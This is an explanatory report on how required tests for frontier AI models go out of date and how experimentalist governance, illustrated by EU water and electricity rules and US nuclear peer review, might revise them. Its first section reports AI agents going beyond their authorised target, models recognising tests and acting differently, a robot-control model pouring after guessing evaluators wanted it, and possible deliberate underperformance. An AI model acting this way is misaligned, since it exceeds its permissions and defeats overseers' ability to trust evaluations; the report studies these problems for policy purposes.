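# Governing frontier AI evaluations through repeated cycles of rule-setting, testing and revision

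## Why tests required of frontier AI models go out of date

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. Companies and governments run evaluations on these models, usually before release and sometimes after. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. An evaluation requirement is a rule, set by law or by a developer's own published policy, that specifies which evaluations must be run, when, by whom and to what standard, and what follows from the results.

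Rules that require a specific test go out of date quickly. A developer can still meet the letter of the rule long after the test has stopped providing any information about how dangerous a model is.

### From threat scenario to decision

Testing begins with a threat scenario, a description of how a model might contribute to severe harm. Suppose the scenario is that a person with basic technical training uses a model to make a biological weapon. Domain experts judge where such a person would get stuck, and they may conclude that laboratory technique is the hard part and book knowledge is easy to come by. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among its member AI developers, calls a test aimed at such an obstacle a "bottleneck assessment". In this case, the testers would measure whether the model can guide novices through laboratory protocols.

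Before the bottleneck assessment, developers often run a test that takes less work. They compare the new model's scores on standard biology benchmarks (sets of tasks with a common scoring method) with those of an older model already judged safe, and they can stop if the new model is plainly weaker. If they are still not reassured after the bottleneck assessment, they can simulate the threat by having novices work through a stand-in for the real sequence of steps, with and without the model, and comparing the success rates.

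A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods: improving prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on the subject, bypassing safeguards, and adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. The institute develops these methods on one set of tasks and tests the model on another, because a model tuned on the test questions would look more able than it is.

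Human experts can grade the answers, or another language model can grade them using a rubric written by experts, with some human grades as a check. Evaluators then compare the score with a reference point, such as how well people do on the same tasks. The developer also compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers further safeguards or limits. The developer can release a model below the threshold as planned, but if the model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, or withholds the model. Deciding whether a score means that a model has reached the threshold takes considerable judgement. The AI Security Institute said it eventually wanted to define in advance which results would count as above each threshold.

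A capability test measures what a model can do. A behaviour test measures what it tends to do when it has some latitude, such as whether it exceeds its permissions or deceives its user. Researchers often call this tendency "propensity". A safeguard test measures how well refusals, filters and similar protections withstand someone determined to bypass them. One kind of result cannot replace another. A model with a dangerous ability may be tolerable behind strong safeguards, but if the rules require only capability tests, the results will not show when someone has broken those safeguards.

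### How a requirement expires

The most obvious way a test goes out of date is saturation, when models score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them or rule out a dangerous capability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), an analysis of 60 benchmarks, focuses on the difficulty of distinguishing the top models. For a safety rule, being unable to rule out a capability is often worse. For example, a rule might let a developer skip costly laboratory studies if its model scores below expert level on a written biology test. While models score below that level, the cheap written test is enough. Once every new model scores above it, no developer can skip the studies on the basis of the test, and a high score doesn't show whether the model could help a novice do real laboratory work.

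OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement of September 2026, that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything in the test, but it cannot show how much more the model can do or whether the next model is more dangerous.

A requirement also goes out of date when it doesn't cover a model's new ability or use. Evaluators choose tests by working back from the threats they have thought of. *SayDo* (2026) extends safety testing from chat to robot control, where a model acts repeatedly on what a camera shows it. A rule that requires only conversational tests would not cover such a model. Sometimes an accident exposes the gap. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task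 is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Smaller changes can also make a requirement out of date. The AI Security Institute would ideally retest a released model when its developer adds web search or when outsiders publish a new agent framework, but a requirement tied to the release date would miss both changes.

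Better elicitation can overturn a test result even when the model has not changed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in the original test and 71% when other researchers gave it new scaffolding. The paper concludes that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound.

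More recent evidence suggests the problem is systematic. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) a model could use on each task. Going beyond the usual budget added only 0.3 percentage points on a software engineering benchmark, but about 12 points on a set of research-level mathematics problems. The mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget tried, 50 million tokens. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. If a rule fixes the budget, tests will therefore tend to understate each generation's abilities by more than the last, and the rule will become laxer even if its wording stays the same.

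The fourth problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, and guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest release did best. Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how often models suspect a test unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signs of unprompted recognition in measurements of a model's internal activity, which were consistent with recognition on about 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

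It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In SayDo's hazardous robot tasks, one open-weight model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the same work found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusal might be correct, decided that the evaluators probably wanted the pour done, and poured. Intervention gives stronger evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressed awareness of being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*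 (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

The effect therefore seems real for some models and tests and small for others. That is enough to weaken a testing requirement, because a reassuring result from a behaviour test is no longer sufficient evidence on its own, and a model could deliberately underperform in a capability test. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A rule that requires only an independent assessment does not specify what should happen in that case.

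### How quickly it happens

Two series of scores from capability benchmarks show how quickly a hard test of general ability can go out of date. Neither benchmark is a safety test, so the scores are only a rough guide to how long a biosecurity evaluation, for example, would last.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3,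 mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run also used an adapted setup. On the standard one, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

ARC-AGI-3 is saturated on the adapted setup but not on the standard one, mostly because the two handle memory differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing how the test software handled GPT-5.6 Sol's memory without changing the model. The official software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). If the law had set a threshold of 30%, whether the model crossed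 it would have depended on how the test software was configured.

The other series is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

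These two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, because models kept running out. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed another 7. Faulty problems can depress a score, but 19 out of 50 cannot account for a climb from 5% to nearly 100%, so most of the rise must come from better models and their use of the larger token budget.

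Epoch has since moved on to harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AIs scored zero. A benchmark's maintainers can switch to harder problems whenever they like, but a regulation that named Tier 4 would still name it until it was amended.

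### Fix the rule, leave it vague, or plan to revise it

Rule-makers can write a particular test into the requirement and accept that it will go out of date. Developers then know what compliance means, and outsiders can check it. But the test becomes less useful over time, and the two benchmarks suggest this may happen in less than a year.

Regulators can also leave the requirement vague. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) finds that regulators in Europe and the United States have mostly done so on purpose, since detailed technical rules would soon be obsolete. Its main example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This wording does not go out of date, but it largely lets providers decide what the state of the art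 is, and they have an interest in how that is decided.

The remaining option is to write a definite requirement and plan from the start to replace it. A public body or a group of companies sets a broad goal, such as keeping models from giving novices serious help with weapons. Individual developers or agencies decide how to test for it and report what they did and found. Their peers review the reports and compare the methods, and the rule-makers use the comparison to revise the requirement, and sometimes the goal, before the next round. Scholars have studied this cycle in other fields since the 1990s and call it experimentalist governance. It suits a subject in which nobody yet knows the right test, provided the revisions keep pace with the models. However, repeated revision makes it harder to say who is accountable, and it gives the companies being tested regular opportunities to change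 the rule in their favor.

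## The experimentalist model, shown on European water law

Experimentalist governance grew out of the work of the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. Dewey observed that people keep to habits that once served them well even after circumstances have changed. He thought governments should therefore treat their policies as "working hypotheses", watch the consequences closely and revise the policies in response. In *Democratic Experimentalism*, Sabel and Simon (2017) suggest that this advice had little effect partly because people found it hard to picture the institutions that would carry it out. Most assumed that an organisation had to be either a market, which has no centre to draw lessons from experience, or a bureaucracy, which relies on stable rules.

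From the middle of the twentieth century, some organisations began to work differently. Sabel and Simon point to Toyota's production system and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. Staff in such organisations follow detailed rules, but they must depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose. They must also report the departure, which triggers a review. If the reviewers agree with the departure, the organisation rewrites the rule for everyone.

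In 1998 the legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel brought Dewey's politics and these practices together in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*. Others soon applied the idea to the European Union, including Eberlein and Kerwer (2002), whose *Theorising the New Modes of European Union Governance* examined the Union's growing use of voluntary performance standards in place of compulsory regulation. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) gave the fullest early account of the European version in *Learning from Difference*, finding the same pattern of rule-making in fields as different as electricity, drug approval and employment policy. Their *Experimentalist governance* (2012) added examples from elsewhere, including American child welfare services and the global trade in forest products.

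### Four functions and two conditions

In the model, a centre works with a number of local units. The centre may be the European Union and the units its member states, or the centre may be a regulator and the units the companies it regulates. Between them they perform four functions:

1. The centre and the units jointly set broad goals, along with provisional measures for judging progress.
2. The units have wide discretion over how to pursue the goals.
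3. In return, the units report regularly on their results and take part in peer review, where others doing comparable work compare those results with what different methods achieved.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures in the light of the comparison, and bring in newcomers whose views have turned out to matter.

Sabel and Zeitlin define the model by these functions because none of them is tied to a particular institution. A committee, an agency or an informal forum can run a peer review, and one peer review can serve several functions at once. This makes the model easy to imitate on paper. Sabel and Simon warn that an organisation that adopts the forms without intending to change anything will mostly produce paperwork and meetings. They also say that the measures need revising as well as the methods, because people learn to manipulate any fixed measure,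 as schools do when they teach to the test.

Two conditions make the model possible. The first is strategic uncertainty, which means that rule-makers know they do not know how to reach their goal. The second is a distribution of power in which no single actor can impose a solution without considering the others' views. Together, these conditions can turn bargaining into joint problem-solving, because governments have less reason to hold fixed positions when they cannot tell which rule would serve them best, and they have to persuade one another when none can dictate the rule.

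In *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021) mention a case in which the first condition failed. An anti-poverty programme of the international financial institutions had the full experimentalist structure, but its officials were convinced they already knew how to reduce poverty and took little interest in what individual countries had learned. The countries noticed this and took part only as a formality.

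*EU regulation between uniformity, differentiation, and experimentalism* (Zeitlin and Rangoni, 2022) adds the condition that units must be interdependent enough to want joint solutions, but not so much that one unit's experiment endangers the rest.

### How European governments worked out what "good" water is

The European Union adopted the Water Framework Directive in 2000, after years of negotiation. It replaced seven detailed directives from the 1970s, which had dealt separately with subjects such as dangerous substances, surface water and water for fish. The new directive set one broad goal, requiring member states to bring their waters to "good status" by 2015.

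The legislators left the meaning of good status largely open. It is ecological as well as chemical, so a river with clean water but no fish would not qualify. But a healthy river in Finland does not contain the same species as a healthy river in Spain, and in 2000 there was no common scale for comparing them. The directive left governments to develop the methods, indicators and numerical values while they carried it out. This is a very open form of the first function, since the legislators set a goal that everyone could support before the measures for it had been written.

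Governments could choose their own measures to get there, but they had to manage water by river basin and set out the measures in a plan for each one. In return for this discretion, they had to report to the European Commission, the Union's executive, on their plans and how they monitored their waters. The Commission publishes progress reports with scoreboards comparing countries.

Much of the comparison happens through the Common Implementation Strategy, which the directive never mentioned. The national officials in charge of water policy, known as the Water Directors, agreed on it with the Commission in 2001. Working groups under the strategy collect existing practice from the member states and turn it into technical guidance, for example on which indicators to use for water quality. A coordination group reviews their work, and the Water Directors meet twice a year to steer the strategy.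 Environmental organisations and industry can nominate experts to the working groups and comment on drafts. The guidance is not binding, but it matters in practice because the Commission's scoreboards use the benchmarks that the groups develop.

The participants call the guidance "living documents" and expect to update it. They also reviewed the strategy's organisation every two years, and added new drafting and expert groups as a result. Expert groups modelled on the working groups helped to prepare further directives. The Commission and member states can also make guidance legally binding through a committee procedure, as they did with guidance on national reporting. The revisions that Sabel and Zeitlin describe changed the measures, the procedures and some of the legislation, but not the headline goal or its date.

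The 1985 directive on environmental impact assessment, a related law, gives a clearer example of a review that changed a legal duty. It requires governments to examine the effects of a construction project before approving it, and requires the Commission to report on the results every five years. Early reviews found that developers were failing to consider alternatives to their projects. The Union then amended the directive to require developers to describe the main alternatives they studied and explain their choice. Scholars disagree about whether this improved many projects. Sabel and Zeitlin quote one who ranked the directive among the worst implemented in European environmental law, and two others who saw signs that it was steering decisions away from some developments.

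### Accountability when nobody can specify the goal

In a representative democracy, agents are usually accountable to principals. A principal gives an agent instructions and later checks whether the agent followed them. Voters are the principal of the legislature, and the legislature is the principal of the agencies that carry out its laws. This arrangement depends on the principal knowing what it wants well enough to give precise instructions, or at least being able to recognise success.

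Suppose a law requires a river authority to test for five pollutants. The authority discovers that counting insect larvae reveals damage the five tests miss, so it spends its budget on counting larvae instead. This breaks the law, but the legislators might well have preferred the larvae counts if they had known about them. An inspector who can only check whether the authority followed the law will punish a useful discovery. But if the inspector allows every departure, authorities will depart from the rules whenever it saves them money.

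Sabel and Zeitlin take their solution to this problem from Nicolaides and colleagues, who in 2003 tried to model the European Union as a principal with the national administrations as its agents. Nicolaides and colleagues assumed, realistically, that the principal had only a vague idea of its goals, and saw that agents who depart from their instructions for selfish reasons will sometimes stumble on an option the principal prefers to any it had considered. They concluded that agents should have discretion but must not use it arbitrarily. An agent must show how it considered the effects on others, explain its decision to people who know enough to judge it, and face possible challenge in court and, preferably, periodic review by its peers.

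Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability. Participants answer for their choices by justifying them to informed peers, and the rule itself may change as a result. The river authority would show its larvae counts to other river authorities. If they found the evidence convincing, the guidance would change for everyone. If they concluded the authority had simply picked the cheaper method, it would have to correct its practice.

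This works only if the peers are candid and pay attention. Sabel and Zeitlin's survey includes a case where they often did neither, the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, which compiles information that national administrations supply. The legal scholar Stijn Smismans interviewed people involved and heard that member states cared mainly about how the final report presented their own position, and hardly read the other countries' reports. Many national offices lacked the staff to answer the agency's requests. Smismans also objected that the administrations were in effect judging their own performance. Peers who share a serious risk, as the operators of American nuclear plants do, have more reason to read one another's reports.

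### Why reluctant parties take part

Sabel and Zeitlin accept that peer review can be useless without some sanction, because participants could make only a token effort or report only what makes them look good. Their main answer is the penalty default, a fallback rule so unwelcome that it pushes the parties to share information and agree on something better.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in a 1989 article on contract law. When a contract does not cover some point, a court fills the gap with a default rule, and the standard advice was to pick the rule that most parties would have agreed on. Ayres and Gertner showed that a less popular rule can work better when one side knows something the other does not. For example, a factory ordering a replacement part may know that it will lose an unusually large sum for each day of delay, while the supplier has no way of knowing this.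 If courts hold suppliers liable for every loss, the factory can keep quiet, but if suppliers are liable only for foreseeable losses, the factory has to mention the risk in order to be covered. The two sides can then bargain over the price and the precautions, so the court does not need to know the best terms itself.

Sabel and Zeitlin extend the idea from single contracts to regimes that write one rule after another. Their best example is the European electricity forum that has met in Florence since 1998, when the Union was opening national electricity markets to competition. The Commission convenes it twice a year, and regulators, ministries, grid operators, power companies, consumer groups and academics attend. The forum had to decide how to charge for cross-border electricity and how to share the limited capacity of the connections between countries. It could not make law, and many of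 its members stood to lose from any given answer. When the talks stalled, the Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law, which might leave an obstructive company worse off than a compromise would. Legislation in 2003 added another threat by allowing a committee of member states to adopt binding rules by a qualified majority if the forum deadlocked.

A simple inequality describes the incentive. Let C be what it costs a party to take part, including the concessions it makes and the information it gives away. Let p be the chance that the authorities impose the default if the party refuses, and D the loss that the default would bring. If taking part removes the threat, then refusing costs p × D on average, and taking part pays when

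C < p × D.

In an invented example, a compromise would cost a grid company €20 million (C) and the default would cost it €200 million (D). If the company puts the chance of the default at 15%, refusing costs it €30 million on average, so it joins the talks. At 5%, refusing costs €10 million on average, so it stays away. The company breaks even at a chance of C/D, or 10%.

In a large forum, the default may take effect whatever one company does, so p is only the amount by which that company's refusal raises the chance of the default. If the default is 10% likely anyway and the company's refusal makes it 15% likely, the refusal costs the company an average of €10 million, and it does better to leave the compromising to others. A company can also reduce C by attending but disclosing very little, so the inequality explains attendance better than it explains candour.

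Sabel and Zeitlin would reject this arithmetic as a description of Florence, because they think nobody there could have put a number on D. The calculation fits what political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy", in which a government lets private parties settle a matter themselves but could step in and do a tolerable job if they failed. The parties can estimate what the government would impose, and they bargain with that in mind. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, ask whether newer forms of governance can be effective without such a shadow. In Florence, according to Sabel and Zeitlin, the authorities had no tolerable solution to fall back on. Competition law deals with cases one at a time and after the event, and it can forbid conduct but cannot design a system of charges for a continent's grid. New legislation would have left gaps that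 somebody still had to fill. On this view, the threat worked because everyone expected the official solution to be unworkable and to cause losses that no one could foresee.

That is convincing for competition law but less so for the 2003 committee, which could adopt usable rules partly because the forum had already worked out the concepts. Burkard Eberlein, whose research supplies much of the evidence about Florence, himself leaned towards the shadow-of-hierarchy reading. A company that cannot calculate D must still decide whether to defy the Commission, so the inequality remains a rough guide to what strengthens or weakens the threat. If a default is so destructive that carrying out the threat would badly hurt the authorities too, the parties may doubt that it will ever happen, and p falls as D rises.

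### What happened to the water

In 2007 Sabel and Zeitlin described how the European institutions were meant to work, and said that the evidence did not yet allow a comprehensive assessment of the results. Results for water are now available, and they are poor. In its 2018 assessment, the European Environment Agency found about 40% of Europe's surface waters in good or high ecological status and 38% in good chemical status, so most had missed the 2015 deadline. *Europe's state of water 2024*, also from the agency, gave 2021 figures of 37% for ecological status and 29% for chemical status. Groundwater did much better, with 77% in good chemical status and 91% in good quantitative status.

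The directive lets governments postpone the deadline by two six-year planning cycles, to 2027, and they have often done so. More than 60% of surface waters would have to improve between 2021 and 2027 to meet the later deadline. Since the previous six years brought no overall improvement, Europe will almost certainly miss this deadline as well.

The figures understate progress somewhat. A lake or a stretch of river is graded by its worst element, so it can improve in several respects and still fail. Governments also monitored more and applied stricter chemical standards in the later period. Most of the chemical failures come from a few long-lived pollutants, such as mercury, that no river authority can remove quickly. No one knows how the same waters would have fared under the seven old directives.

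Still, it is hard to argue from this record that the cycle achieves its goals. In its 2019 review, the Commission judged the directive largely sound and blamed the missed targets on insufficient funding, slow implementation, and a failure to bring farming and other policies into line. If that is right, the cycle did a good part of its job under the model. Governments that had no common scale in 2000 now largely agree on what good status means and how far they are from it. But strategic uncertainty was never the main obstacle to reducing fertiliser runoff. Everyone already knew that it harms rivers, and the remaining difficulty was who would pay to stop it. The postponements also made the threat of enforcement remote, which means a low p in the inequality. A regime for testing AI models could likewise produce better evaluations every year without anyone being obliged to act on the results.

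### The dispute over whether the model exists and works

Political scientists had doubts about the model before the water figures were available. Börzel (2012) asked in the subtitle of *Experimentalist governance in the EU* whether it was "the emperor's new clothes". Börzel also asked how the model differs from existing concepts of governance, how common it is in the Union compared with the alternatives, how it affects policy outcomes and the Union's overall structure, and whether it eases or worsens the Union's democratic deficit.

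In *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, from the same symposium, Fossum (2012) finds the concept useful for describing how large and diverse polities make policy, but thinks that nobody can judge what it contributes to democracy without paying more attention to elected representation. The water directive illustrates this concern, because unelected civil servants, experts and invited organisations worked out what good status means.

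Sabel and Zeitlin partly answered this objection in 2007. They argued that peer review unsettles established authority, because a government that has to justify its choices against those of other governments gives its critics at home better material. They did not claim that peer review is democratic in itself. The European Employment Strategy began as a closed exercise among officials, but once it compared national policies in public, anti-poverty groups and local authorities demanded to take part. Public comparison can therefore draw in more people, but pressure groups are not elected representatives either, so Fossum's objection stands. In their rejoinder, *Experimentalism in the EU* (2012), Sabel and Zeitlin argued that experimentalist forms spread as the problem facing governments shifts from ignorance to uncertainty. Roughly, an ignorant government lacks knowledge that somebody else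 has and can bargain for it, whereas under uncertainty nobody has the knowledge yet. This distinction is also their best answer on whether the concept is new, since older theories of bargaining assume that somebody already has the knowledge.

Eberlein raised a different problem in 2010, based on research on the electricity forum. If the cycle succeeds, people learn which rules work and can then see who wins and who loses, so conflict returns and conventional enforcement takes over. Eberlein expected experimentalist methods to matter less as uncertainty fell, but not to disappear. Rangoni and Zeitlin tested this by following European electricity rules from the 1990s to 2019, using official documents and 25 interviews. Electricity was a demanding case because it is politically charged and involves large sums, conditions that critics including Börzel had considered unfavourable to the model.

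Their strongest evidence concerns how capacity on electricity connections between countries is allocated. In the 1990s, grid operators mostly allocated it first come, first served, in proportion to requests, or under long-term contracts that favoured the established companies. After comparing experience, including new auctions on the border between Spain and France, the forum's members agreed on auctions, and a 2003 law made them binding. Members then disagreed over whether to sell capacity separately from the electricity itself or together with it. Selling them separately was simpler and more common, but after trials in several regions, especially one linking France, Belgium and the Netherlands, people came to favour selling them together, and the European association of power companies publicly reversed its position. Two ways of linking the regional markets then competed. A German-Danish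 version twice failed to launch and produced economically incoherent results when it finally ran, so the forum chose the other, which calculates prices and flows for all borders at once. The European energy regulators' agency estimates that this method brings benefits of about €1 billion a year. At each step, the rule-makers also scheduled a further review.

The evidence on cross-border charges is weaker. The 2003 law provided for reviews, and in 2013 the regulators' agency recommended a new framework, but the Commission had still not adopted it when Rangoni and Zeitlin wrote. They explain that the existing charges worked reasonably well, involved only about €200 million a year, and mattered less than problems that the Union was tackling by other means. This may be true, but the case still does not show a review leading to revision. Similarly, the industry and its regulators set up committees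 between 2015 and 2017 to propose changes to the detailed grid rules, but these had not yet led to any amendments.

Rangoni and Zeitlin conclude that the model tends to reinforce itself, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this in general from one sector. Another paper, *EU Experimentalist Governance in Times of Crisis*, defends the model in two other hard cases, financial regulation and the annual coordination of national economic policies. Zeitlin is one of the model's originators, so research by people with less invested in it would carry more weight.

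Zeitlin and Rangoni later compared electricity with bank supervision in the euro area. They found that the rules in both fields had become uniform and increasingly detailed, which the original model did not predict and which leaves local units much less discretion. According to the paper, governments accepted these rules because national officials helped to revise them regularly based on experience. In banking, the European Central Bank has the final say on licences and can take over the supervision of smaller banks, but it had never used the second power, and national authorities held 21 of the 27 votes on the board that must approve major decisions. The finding suggests that strict common rules are compatible with experimentation if the experimentation happens between versions of the rules. But if a detailed, uniform rulebook counts as experimentalist whenever officials revise it together,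 the concept becomes broader, and Börzel's question about what sets the model apart becomes harder to answer.

Other research treats experimentalism as a matter of degree. Mathieu and Rangoni (2019) found that it varied over time and between European electricity and telecommunications, two sectors that scholars often consider alike, and traced the differences to the level of uncertainty and to how the parties' preferences aligned. *Architecture and policymaking*, a study of European energy regulation, finds that the same formal procedures can operate in an experimentalist way at one time and a hierarchical way at another, and that uncertainty rises and falls in cycles. A statute that provides for reports, peer review and revision is therefore poor evidence that a regime learns. A rule that changed because of a review's findings, over the objections of somebody who preferred the old one, is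 better evidence.

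## Peer review among American nuclear plants

American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and the inspections once contributed to a company's leaders losing their jobs. The practice grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for the President, wanted strict federal rules but said that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists four themes in the commission's recommendations, all concerned more with people than with equipment: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience, and professionalism.

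In December 1979, two months after the recommendations, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit company now based in Atlanta. Utility chief executives make up most of its board, and members' dues fund most of its budget. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), checks whether plants obey the law, while INPO compares them with the industry's best practice, which is often a higher standard.

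### One evaluation from start to finish

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described its evaluations as of about 2010. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest worked for other utilities and joined for that one visit.

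The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and then two weeks on site. Inspectors watched the operating crew handle simulated emergencies and, where the timing allowed, watched the reactor start up or shut down. They examined operations, maintenance, engineering and training, as well as practices common to all departments, such as how well staff corrected the faults they found. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to tick boxes. Writing the report took another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president could take one more. The plant then had to set out what it would do about each problem. If a lesson seemed useful elsewhere, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the plant.

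INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50% were 2s, and 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Executives with weak plants usually described what they were doing to improve them, and other companies sometimes offered to lend them staff. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1. The private meeting comes close to what Sabel and Zeitlin mean by dynamic accountability, because the executives knew enough about running reactors to recognise a poor explanation.

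The grades also affected insurance. Plant owners insure against damage to their own sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not copy them, and NEIL charged better-graded plants less. No owner had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

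INPO has since changed the process. According to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), full reviews by 18 to 25 experts now alternate with smaller visits, and analysts follow each plant's data in between. Plants that are doing better get smaller teams for the intermediate visit, down to a basic team of four. This spares strong plants some work, but it also means that fewer outsiders look around a plant whose data seem healthy. INPO still depends heavily on borrowed people. According to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), it has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, and it expected utilities to lend it another 650 for short assignments in 2025.

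INPO also revises its standards between visits, and a report from one plant can help change them for every plant. Members must report equipment failures and other events, the most urgent within six working days. When INPO sees a dangerous trend, it can issue recommendations that every plant must act on, as it did in 2014 after a rise in serious engineering events. Evaluation teams later check whether each plant's response worked.

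### Why the utilities cooperated

The standard explanation comes from *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study based on more than a hundred interviews. Officials told Rees that before the Three Mile Island accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they saw that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all the utilities. They had good reason to think so, since the reaction to the accident kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades.

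However, a shared danger was not enough on its own to make operators form INPO. Four years before the Three Mile Island accident, Congress required all reactor operators to contribute if a major accident at one plant cost more than its own insurance covered (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). This made operators liable for one another's accidents, but they set up nothing like INPO. The same law article attributes this partly to the fact that nobody had to pay until after an accident. Three Mile Island made the loss real and made operators realise that they carried large uninsured risks at their own plants, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives as their reason for forming INPO.

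The NRC's power over the plants mattered as well. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the owner's response, INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which draws on Rees's research, INPO achieved this by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

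At least three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals, and pressure from INPO alone had not fixed the plant. Tighter federal control was the penalty default, and Rees argued in a later article with Neil Gunningham that the industry's self-regulation depends on the continued threat of such control.

It probably also helped that the utilities barely competed. For most of INPO's early history, they sold electricity mainly in their own territories, so a company lost little by showing another how it ran its control room. Some utilities now compete, but INPO says they still share what they learn about safety.

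### What improved, and why

The industry's record since the 1980s is good. By about 2010 it had cut its rate of radiation accidents to about a sixth of the 1980s level, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. At the end of 2024 the median capability factor, roughly the share of its full output that a plant can supply, was above 93%, though this measures reliability more than safety. INPO also reports that far fewer plants now receive low grades, but gives no figures.

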